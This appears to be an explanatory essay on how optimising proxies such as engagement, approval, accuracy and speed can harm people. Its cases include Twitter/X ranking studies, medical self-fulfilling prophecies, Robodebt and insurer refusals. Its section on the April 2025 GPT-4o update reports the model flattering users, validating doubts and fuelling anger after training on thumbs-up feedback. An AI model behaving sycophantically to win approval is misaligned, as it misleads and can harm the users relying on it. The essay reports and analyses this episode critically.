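The goal is even harder to record on social media. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, platforms want to keep users entertained so that they see more advertisements, but this aim is too general to determine which post to show a particular user next. Platforms instead predict engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time.

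Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether engagement matches what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. For each user they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order.

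The researchers report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Overall, users were slightly more likely to want tweets like the algorithm's (0.06 SD), but they were less likely to want political tweets like the ones it chose (0.18 SD). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it was an improvement by the company's metric.

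One remedy is to rank tweets by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the same tweets, and the resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile. This was almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely solved this problem, although the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user.

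In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why engagement is misleading. They asked 715 American users of X about their values, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The values in the posts overall correlated moderately with users' own (0.30 on average), but the values that the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

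Users' likes and reposts fitted their values well, but their replies did not. Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies are weighted this heavily, correctly predicting that a post will provoke an angry reply pushes the post up the feed, and the system then treats the reply as further evidence that the user wants similar posts. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop experimentally, and their data on individual engagement come from just 961 actions by 149 people.

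### Experiments that changed people's feeds

A tweet that annoys someone for a minute may have no lasting effect. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. Engagement fell, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might not reveal its influence, because its effects could persist. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed engaged more with X (0.14 SD), and their views on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine became more conservative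 (0.12 SD overall). The opposite switch had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off.

Neither change affected people's well-being, their party allegiance or affective polarisation, which is hostility between supporters of opposing parties. People will disagree about whether a conservative shift is a harm, but engagement metrics don't record it, and it appeared together with higher engagement. The asymmetry also matters for anyone who plans to watch a system and switch it off if things get worse, because switching it off may not undo its earlier effects.

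*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that altered the ranking itself. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension. For a week, it moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the opposing party became about 2.1 degrees warmer among people who saw fewer of these posts and 2.5 degrees colder among those who saw more. The first group also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, and the second group felt more so, but this effect had gone by the final survey.

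*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and longest of these experiments. It covered 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election, and compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another inserted news from credible outlets. Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side.

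All of these effects are small, and several of the outcomes that critics worry about most did not change. The experiments may understate what a platform could achieve, since the browser extensions worked only on computers and could not change what people chose to post. But there is currently much stronger evidence that engagement ranking makes feeds angrier than that it makes people worse off.

The alternatives also did the platforms little harm. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. In the six-month experiment, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. According to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, an alternative ranking on the platform Bluesky gave users a more accurate picture of social norms without making the site less enjoyable.

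Platforms can apparently keep users without polarising them, which is encouraging for anyone trying to persuade a platform to change. But an optimiser may still polarise users. If its objective omits hostility, as in the stylised feed model, it will increase hostility for even a tiny gain in engagement.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

Chatbot developers use approval much as platforms use engagement. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

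OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was a sensible signal to add because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

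Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, which cover mathematics, coding and conversation. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It gave the good test results more weight than the few testers' impressions and launched the model.

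The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, in such tests, and the update had trained the model to earn the same kind of feedback. High ratings could show that the training had worked, but not that highly rated answers were still good for people. In its first statement, which a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

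Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, try some models on volunteers first, and block launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics looked good.

This episode comes closer than the hospital or feed studies to showing that optimising a proxy harder makes things worse. OpenAI rewarded approval more strongly, users in the test approved, and the model became worse in a way no launch test measured. But this explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company gives no figures for how much the thumbs signal contributed or how many people the model harmed.

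### Blaming the label instead of the accuracy

One could reply that accuracy did not cause the harm in any of these cases. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases can be fixed by changing the data a model learns from rather than the training method. In the example with groups A and B, a model that predicted the number of conditions would treat the groups alike, and making it more accurate would help the sickest patients in both. Baumann, who helped Allegheny County in Pennsylvania build a system for directing rental assistance to tenants, likewise argues that machine learning can benefit society if it has appropriate objectives.

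The reply is right about the cause, but accepting it means accepting most of what the critics claim. If the label is wrong, a high accuracy score does not reveal the error, and improving accuracy further can make matters worse. Ragnedda and Ruiu write that the hospital algorithm was "competently predicting the wrong thing", which is why they want audits to examine who chose a system's objective.

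Finding the fault also requires a measure of the goal other than the label. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the bias because they had diagnoses and blood tests to compare with the scores. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data, but only after the researchers contacted it. An organisation that doubts its label would probably gain more from such a check than from another point of accuracy.

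A better label may still be incomplete. The number of chronic conditions comes from medical records, which include only conditions that somebody has diagnosed. Black patients in the study had more active illnesses than White patients (1.9 against 1.2) but made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9). If fewer visits left some of their conditions undiagnosed, a model trained on diagnoses would also underestimate their needs, though probably by less than the cost model did. For social media, a good label may not exist, because polarisation is a relationship between groups of people and would be hard to measure from one user's response to a single post.

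## Accurate predictions that lead to worse decisions

A model can accurately predict the right outcome and still lead people to make worse decisions. For example, a hospital's model might reliably forecast which patients will be alive in six months. But to decide whom to treat, its doctors need to know how much difference the treatment would make to each patient.

### Risk and benefit

Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome if an organisation acts and Y(0) for their outcome if it does not. When Y is something good, such as survival, the benefit of acting is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, because the organisation either acts or doesn't. Past records therefore show outcomes but not the benefit of acting, and a model trained on them in the usual way learns to predict outcomes.

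An accurate prediction is sometimes enough to make a good decision. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Everyone knows what an umbrella does, so the only thing left to predict is rain.

The people at highest risk may not be the ones who would benefit most from help when the effect of that help is unknown or varies from person to person. Many American localities rank homeless people with a tool called the VI-SPDAT, which estimates their chance of returning to homelessness within two years without extra housing support. When resources are limited, ranking people by how much they would benefit can produce a larger average improvement. Raji and colleagues accept that ranking by risk reflects a widely shared wish to protect the worst-off, and they want organisations to choose openly between the two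 instead of inheriting the choice from whichever tool they adopt.

### A model that scores better as patients do worse

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise the hospital to treat fewer people. It decides to reserve radiotherapy for those likely to live longest, and researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital follows the model's predictions and treats patients with slow-growing tumours, although fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

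Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Policy | Slow tumours: survivors | Fast tumours: survivors | Average survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat slow tumours only | 60 | 20 | 40% | 0.71 |

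The AUC compares every survivor with every patient who died. The model gives slow tumours the higher score, so a pair counts as 1 if the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one. It counts as a half if both had the same kind, and as 0 otherwise.

Treat everyone: (60 × 60 + ½ × (60 × 40 + 40 × 60)) ÷ (100 × 100) = 0.60

Treat slow tumours only: (60 × 80 + ½ × (60 × 40 + 20 × 80)) ÷ (80 × 120) ≈ 0.71

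Twenty more people die under the new policy, and the model's score improves because it predicted those deaths. If the hospital takes the model to predict survival for slow tumours and death for fast ones, its accuracy also rises, from 120 correct predictions for the 200 patients under the old policy to 140 under the new one.

The model's accuracy also adds to the harm. Suppose the hospital still treats half its patients but picks them with a model that is no better than chance. Half of the patients with fast tumours then keep their treatment, 30 of the 100 patients with fast tumours survive, and average survival across all patients is 45%. With the accurate model, average survival is 40%, because each additional fast tumour the model identifies means one more patient loses a treatment that might have worked. The hospital could have treated only the fast tumours, which would have halved the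 number of treatments and kept average survival at 50%.

### When harm and a good score go together

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. Their theorems cover a simple setting with one binary feature, such as fast or slow growth. In this setting, a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one now treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold.

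In this setting, a model is harmful if and only if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a group that benefits from it, or to give treatment to a group that is harmed by it. A model is certain to be self-fulfilling if treatment goes to patients with a good predicted outcome and makes neither group worse off. A model is therefore both harmful and self-fulfilling if a hospital that used to treat everyone uses it to reserve a beneficial treatment for the patients with the best predicted outcomes. Neither condition depends on how well the model predicted outcomes in the old records, so a model with a high AUC before launch can still be harmful and self-fulfilling.

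Some doctors do ration treatment in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Withholding the treatment harms these patients if it would have helped them, and a prediction of survival cannot show whether it would have.

If doctors treat the patients at highest risk instead, the model's score can fall while outcomes improve. Suppose the hospital in the tumour example originally treated nobody and now uses the model to direct radiotherapy to fast tumours. Average survival rises from 40% to 50%, while the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. Withdrawing the model because its score had dropped would lead to more deaths. Yet according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive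 performance.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, treatment either did not change or changed only for groups in which it makes no difference. A model calibrated on old records predicts each group's old survival rate, so if its predictions still hold after deployment, survival has not changed. In the example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumours will survive, but only 20% do. A shortfall like this suggests that the model has done harm, and survival above the prediction suggests that it has helped, though a change in the mix of patients could cause either.

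To see whether harmful self-fulfilling models require unusual conditions, the researchers simulated many combinations of patients and treatments. The log-odds of the outcome (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative) depended on the patient's group, x, and treatment, t:

log-odds = β₀ + βₓx + βₜt + βₓₜxt

The last term lets the treatment work better in one group than in the other. The researchers varied the coefficients within ranges they considered reasonable and compared the AUC before and after deployment. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when treatment effects were not extreme and did not differ much between the groups. They also appeared when treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case for which the theorem gives no guarantee. In some simulations the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

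The experiments used no patient data, so they show that the problem can arise in ordinary conditions but not how often it does. Real models use many features, and real doctors rarely treat everyone or no one.

### One outcome with several causes

A forecast is also a poor guide when different people need different kinds of help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) quotes an education researcher who says, "You don't improve things by predicting them better."

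In one example, a college wants students to return for a second year. Students return only if they have enough time to study and know enough calculus. A quarter of students lack the time and, independently, a quarter lack the calculus. On average, out of every 16 students, nine have neither problem, three lack only time, three lack only calculus and one lacks both.

A perfect forecast identifies the seven students who will leave. If the college tutors all seven in calculus, it keeps only the three whose sole problem was calculus. A test that identifies just those three lets the college keep the same number of students with three tutoring places instead of seven. If a place costs half of what keeping a student is worth, tutoring all seven loses money, while tutoring only the three returns twice its cost. But the test misses four of the seven who will leave, so its accuracy at predicting who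 leaves is 75%, compared with 100% for the forecast.

Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that a perfect forecast is the most useful single piece of information only if one action would produce a good outcome for everybody. Except in special cases, this also holds when the forecast is one of several measurements. They assume that every cause is either present or absent and, optimistically, that the college knows how the causes combine. The result concerns waste more than harm, since the unnecessary tutoring hurts nobody directly. But the tutoring uses money that could have bought the other students time to study.

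### Eight systems and seven objections

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that problems like these affect a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimisation. In these systems, machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an organisation uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications and examined eight that they considered especially consequential. The eight predict pre-trial risk, child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of college, creditworthiness, suicide, medical risk and life insurance risk.

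"Against Predictive Optimization" argues that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. For example, a court that sets high bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. A tool may also predict the wrong outcome. One of the eight tools the paper examines, a hospital algorithm, predicted patients' costs instead of their health needs. Tools may also be used on people unlike those in their training data. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for American courts, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so its thresholds lead to too much detention.

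The remaining objections are that social outcomes are hard to predict by any method, that technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance between groups, that giving people a proper way to contest decisions reduces the promised savings, and that people adapt their behaviour to the tool. For example, one proposal would have allocated donor kidneys partly by how long patients were likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of getting a donor kidney, which would have discouraged them from protecting their own.

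*AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, the researchers' summary for a general audience in AI as Normal Technology, reports that every objection applies to all eight systems. The researchers conclude that developers should have to justify such systems before anyone uses them, and they offer 27 questions to help people challenge the systems. They chose the eight for their importance rather than at random, and some of the evidence is partial or circumstantial, often because developers disclose little. The review shows that these flaws are common in prominent systems, but it does not measure how many of the systems leave people worse off than before.

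### Results from schools, courts and hospitals

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations should treat introducing a predictive system as a change of policy and judge it by its effects on people. Studies of four American systems had mixed results, and none showed the kind of harm in the tumour example.

Wisconsin's dropout warnings are fairly accurate. Since 2012 the state has estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined predictions for about 215,000 pupils and found an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

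The researchers tested whether a high-risk label helped pupils by comparing those just above and just below the cut-off, who should be alike except for the label. They estimate that the label raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12, so it may have had no effect. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cut-off. An earlier randomised trial of similar systems in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no other effects.

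The Wisconsin scores also show how greater accuracy for a group can put its members at a disadvantage. The scores understated most pupils' chances of graduating, but were more accurate for non-White pupils. Among pupils whose true chance was 80%, White pupils scored about 35% and non-White pupils about 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

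The advising trial led by Georgia State University tested predictions together with extra staff. It covered just over 10,000 students at 11 universities, all from low-income families or the first in their family to go to college. Half got the usual advice. The others also got degree planning, alerts that came partly from analytics software, and a dedicated adviser, usually with 150 students or fewer. *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the final report by the independent evaluator, Ithaka S+R, gives a six-year graduation rate of 70% for both groups. But at Georgia State, the rate was 68% with the programme and 61% without it.

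Georgia State was the only university to run the programme for six years instead of three, which may explain its better result. The result could also be due to chance. The evaluators tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant, so they should expect about two significant results even if the programme did nothing. They found two, Georgia State's and a negative one. Georgia State's p-value of 0.018 makes chance a less convincing explanation for its gain. Even if the gain is real, nobody can tell how much of it came from the predictions rather than the extra advisers.

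New Jersey's pretrial reform is even harder to interpret. In January 2017 the state almost eliminated cash bail and began giving judges scores from the Public Safety Assessment. Evidence for Action's *Myth Busted* (2026) reports that the pretrial jail population fell 44%, from 8,899 in 2015 to 4,976 in 2019. It also describes a study comparing New Jersey with a weighted mix of places without bail reform, which found no increase in gun violence. According to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*, an evaluation by the research organisation MDRC found that the number of people who spent ten or more days in jail fell by a third. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial incarceration, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

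The reform appears to have kept many people out of jail, but the risk tool was only one part of it. The state also introduced trial deadlines, supervision for released defendants and the option of detention without bail. Some of the fall since 2015 may have come before the reform began. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that developed the tool, also funded MDRC's evaluation, which is a reason for some caution but not for dismissing the results.

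Unlike the Wisconsin system, the sepsis model sold by the health software company Epic was inaccurate. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wang and colleagues report that an outside study in 2021 measured 0.63. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Staff can start to ignore alerts when there are so many. Epic later stopped selling the model in its original one-size-fits-all form.

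Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that such results could have a more favourable explanation. If an alert prompts treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert appears in the records as a false alarm. Missed cases then make up a larger share of the remaining sepsis cases, so the model looks worse than it is. Accuracy figures alone neither rule this out nor provide evidence that it happened. Before-and-after comparisons suggest that a different sepsis system reduced deaths.

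### More accuracy or more places

An organisation that wants better outcomes can improve its predictions or help more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares the two. Suppose a tutoring programme has places for a share α of pupils and gives them to the pupils with the highest predicted benefit. The predictions explain a share γ² of the variation in benefit. If benefits follow a normal distribution, the gain from a small increase in α is about γ/α times the gain from an equal increase in γ.

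For example, if the programme reaches 2% of pupils and the predictions explain 4% of the variation, then α is 0.02, γ is 0.2 and the ratio is 10. Extra places are the better investment unless raising α by 0.01 costs more than ten times as much as raising γ by 0.01. A programme this small turns away many pupils who would benefit almost as much as those it accepts. With better predictions, it would only replace some of the accepted pupils with others who would benefit a little more.

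*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) takes a similar approach to a different aim, finding the people in greatest need. Using records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, it reports that greatly increasing the number of people an agency can screen does more good than greatly improving accuracy. In theory, small improvements in accuracy are most valuable when a model is very poor or already very good, so the last few points of accuracy can still be worth paying for.

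In Wisconsin, more accurate predictions seem to have added little. Perdomo and colleagues found that data on schools and districts alone could identify a group of pupils at least as suitable for help as the group chosen by individual risk scores. Adding pupils' own test scores, absences and disciplinary records made the predictions slightly more accurate but did not improve the choice of pupils. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, so the state could do a lot by giving those schools more resources. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

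Perdomo's formula applies to services that mostly do people good, and it assumes that planners know the costs and can predict benefits directly. It does not apply to detention or fraud investigations, where reaching more people may mean harming more of them. In those cases, accuracy also spares people who should be left alone.

### The decisions people made before

Defenders of predictive systems can reply that the alternative is rarely a perfect decision. Liu, Raji and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the model. Judges would rely on their own discretion, and housing authorities would rank applicants by categories that loosely combine local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help. Under New Jersey's old system, people stayed in jail because they could not afford bail. Even a mediocre forecast of risk could be a fairer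 reason to detain someone than poverty. Several of Wang and colleagues' objections also apply to human judges, who cannot foresee the future either and may treat groups unequally.

This is the right comparison, but the model does not always do better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues already define harm relative to the previous policy, and in the tumour example that policy was better. If the hospital had to halve its treatments anyway, its doctors might also have reserved them for the patients they expected to live longest. In that case, a model would make things worse if it predicted survival more accurately than the doctors, but not otherwise.

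Predicting benefits instead of outcomes would avoid this mistake, but only if staff act on the predictions. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers access to a tool that recommended the programme with the greatest estimated benefit for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

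## How speed multiplies errors and costs

A faster system usually handles more cases, so it can harm more people even if its error rate falls. The added harm depends on how many errors people correct and on what would have happened to the extra cases without the system.

### Errors, volume and review

The arithmetic is simple:

total harm = cases × average harm per case − harm that review prevents.

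If only wrong decisions do harm, the average harm per case is the error rate multiplied by the harm of one error.

Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets 5% of them wrong. Its staff can correct up to 100 errors a week, so they correct all 50. The office then buys a system that makes 10,000 decisions a week and gets 2% wrong. Staff can correct only 100 of the resulting 200 errors. Accuracy has risen from 95% to 98% and throughput has risen tenfold, but 100 people a week are now left with a wrong decision. The new system would need an error rate of 1% or less for staff to correct every error.

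This assumes that staff hear about errors, for example because people complain. If staff have to find the errors themselves by rechecking decisions, the new system does worse.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a week | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors a week | 50 | 200 |
| Left uncorrected, if people report errors and staff can correct 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Left uncorrected, if staff recheck 1,000 decisions chosen at random | 0 | 180 |

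In the last row, staff who used to recheck every decision now recheck a tenth of them and find about 20 of the 200 errors. They would find more if they could start with the system's least certain decisions, and fewer if long runs of correct decisions made them careless. A faster decision system needs more capacity to correct its mistakes, just as a faster content feed needs more frequent reviews of its objective.

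Whether the new system reduces errors or adds them depends on what would have happened to the other 9,000 cases without it. If the office had to decide them anyway and hired more people to do it the old way, it would have made 500 errors a week instead of 200, so the new system is an improvement. If the office would have left those 9,000 people alone, none of the errors in their cases would have happened without the new system.

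### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued hundreds of thousands of people whom the government would otherwise have left alone. It used simple automation to match two sets of records and do some division, with no machine learning. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. The report's overview, reproduced in a law blog's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains how the scheme worked.

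For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income people declared while on benefits with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it used the discrepancies to choose the 20,000 or so files most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer then checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

Under Robodebt, the person had to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or accepted the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly across the fortnights of the employment period, which was often recorded as a whole year. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

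A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claim a benefit of A$500 a fortnight only while she is out of work. She would owe nothing, because she had no income while claiming. But averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 (these rates are illustrative), that income would cut her benefit to A$50. The system would therefore calculate that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all, and could add a 10% penalty.

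The last stage of the scheme's limited release involved about 1,000 people. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files, which had probably yielded most of the money, but the department assumed that hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies must mean as many debts. An error rate measured on the first cases a system handles may not hold for the rest, because an organisation that ranks its cases well will deal with the clearest ones first.

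The department also moved the work of review from its officers to the recipients, who had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In pilots in 2015, about 40% of recipients had made contact. At that rate, if the department sent 20,000 notices a week, nobody would question the debts of 12,000 people each week. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

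According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the pilot results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Senior officials nevertheless measured success by "the numbers of reviews completed and the amount of savings achieved". By those measures the scheme was doing very well. Briefings to the minister described unprecedented numbers of reviews but did not mention the staff's concerns.

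Newspapers were reporting demonstrably wrong debts by Christmas 2016, but the scheme did not end until mid-2020. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show that the scheme carried out about 220,000 online reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

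The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action, which paid out about A$112 million in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share that money. Those who chose an individual assessment will start to receive it in mid-2028, almost 12 years after the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, but The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

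Speed turned Robodebt's bad rule into a disaster across the country before anyone stopped it, but speed was not the only cause. The rule was unlawful at any volume, and officials concealed legal advice from the Ombudsman. Robodebt is also not evidence that greater accuracy does harm, because averaging was less accurate than the officers' checks it replaced. Even a good rule would have needed a serious system for correcting mistakes, since an error rate of 2% across 1.15 million reviews would have produced about 23,000 wrong results.

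### Faster review by American health insurers

More than half of Americans eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, have chosen a private plan known as Medicare Advantage. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must agree to a treatment before it will pay. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines how the three largest insurers handled requests for post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after a stroke or a fall. It draws on more than 280,000 pages of company documents.

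UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The company's overall refusal rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so anyone tracking just the overall figure would have missed these increases.

During this period the company was automating parts of the process. In early 2021 it tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff should review. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the tests produced "faster handle times" and more refusals, and the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The company therefore believed that the model made its reviews both faster and more accurate, and the committee tentatively approved the model.

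The documents do not prove that automation caused the rise in refusals. Staff still made the final decision to refuse, and the investigators call the data troubling whether the cause was technology or human discretion. A refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, although a 2022 audit by the health department's inspector general had found that wrongful refusals were especially likely in post-acute care.

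Some of the most serious claims remain allegations. Media reports said UnitedHealthcare's performance goals for its reviewers included sticking closely to an algorithm's recommendations. In one case, the algorithm appears to have projected that a patient would need 16.6 days of care, and the patient's lawyer says a refusal arrived on the 17th day.

At CVS, another of the three insurers, the refusal rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but the number of requests that needed authorisation rose by 57.5% while membership grew by about 40%. At a constant refusal rate, that means about 12% more refusals per member. In 2022 CVS also dropped a plan to require fewer authorisations because the change would have sacrificed too much in savings. Automation makes this problem worse if it lowers the cost of each review, because an insurer can then profit from reviewing requests that it would once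 have approved unchecked.

Patients can appeal, but in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal against and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to reverse its mistakes early, but also to refuse care to the people least likely to appeal.

### Coding tools and the cost of maintenance

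Software provides better evidence on speed because developers record every change they make. If an AI tool helps them write code quickly but the code is hard to understand, somebody else may later have to deal with bugs and slow repairs.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller et al., 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed. For example, if code warnings rose by 50% in the projects with Cursor and by 15% in the others, the estimated effect would be an increase of about 30% (1.50 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30). The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor.

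Work sped up for two months, with commits (saved sets of changes) rising by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, but there was no significant gain after that. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30% and a code complexity score rose by 42%, and both increases persisted.

Projects seem to have had more warnings mostly because they had more code. After He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. More warnings and greater complexity led to slower work later. But the researchers estimated that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, so the speed-up probably faded partly because developers stopped using the tool.

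He and colleagues identified adopters by their Cursor settings files, which don't show how much anyone used the tool. They also studied tools from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may write better code. However, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found much the same with agents that can write whole features on their own, with warnings rising by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Only projects with no sign of earlier AI coding tools got a lasting increase in speed.

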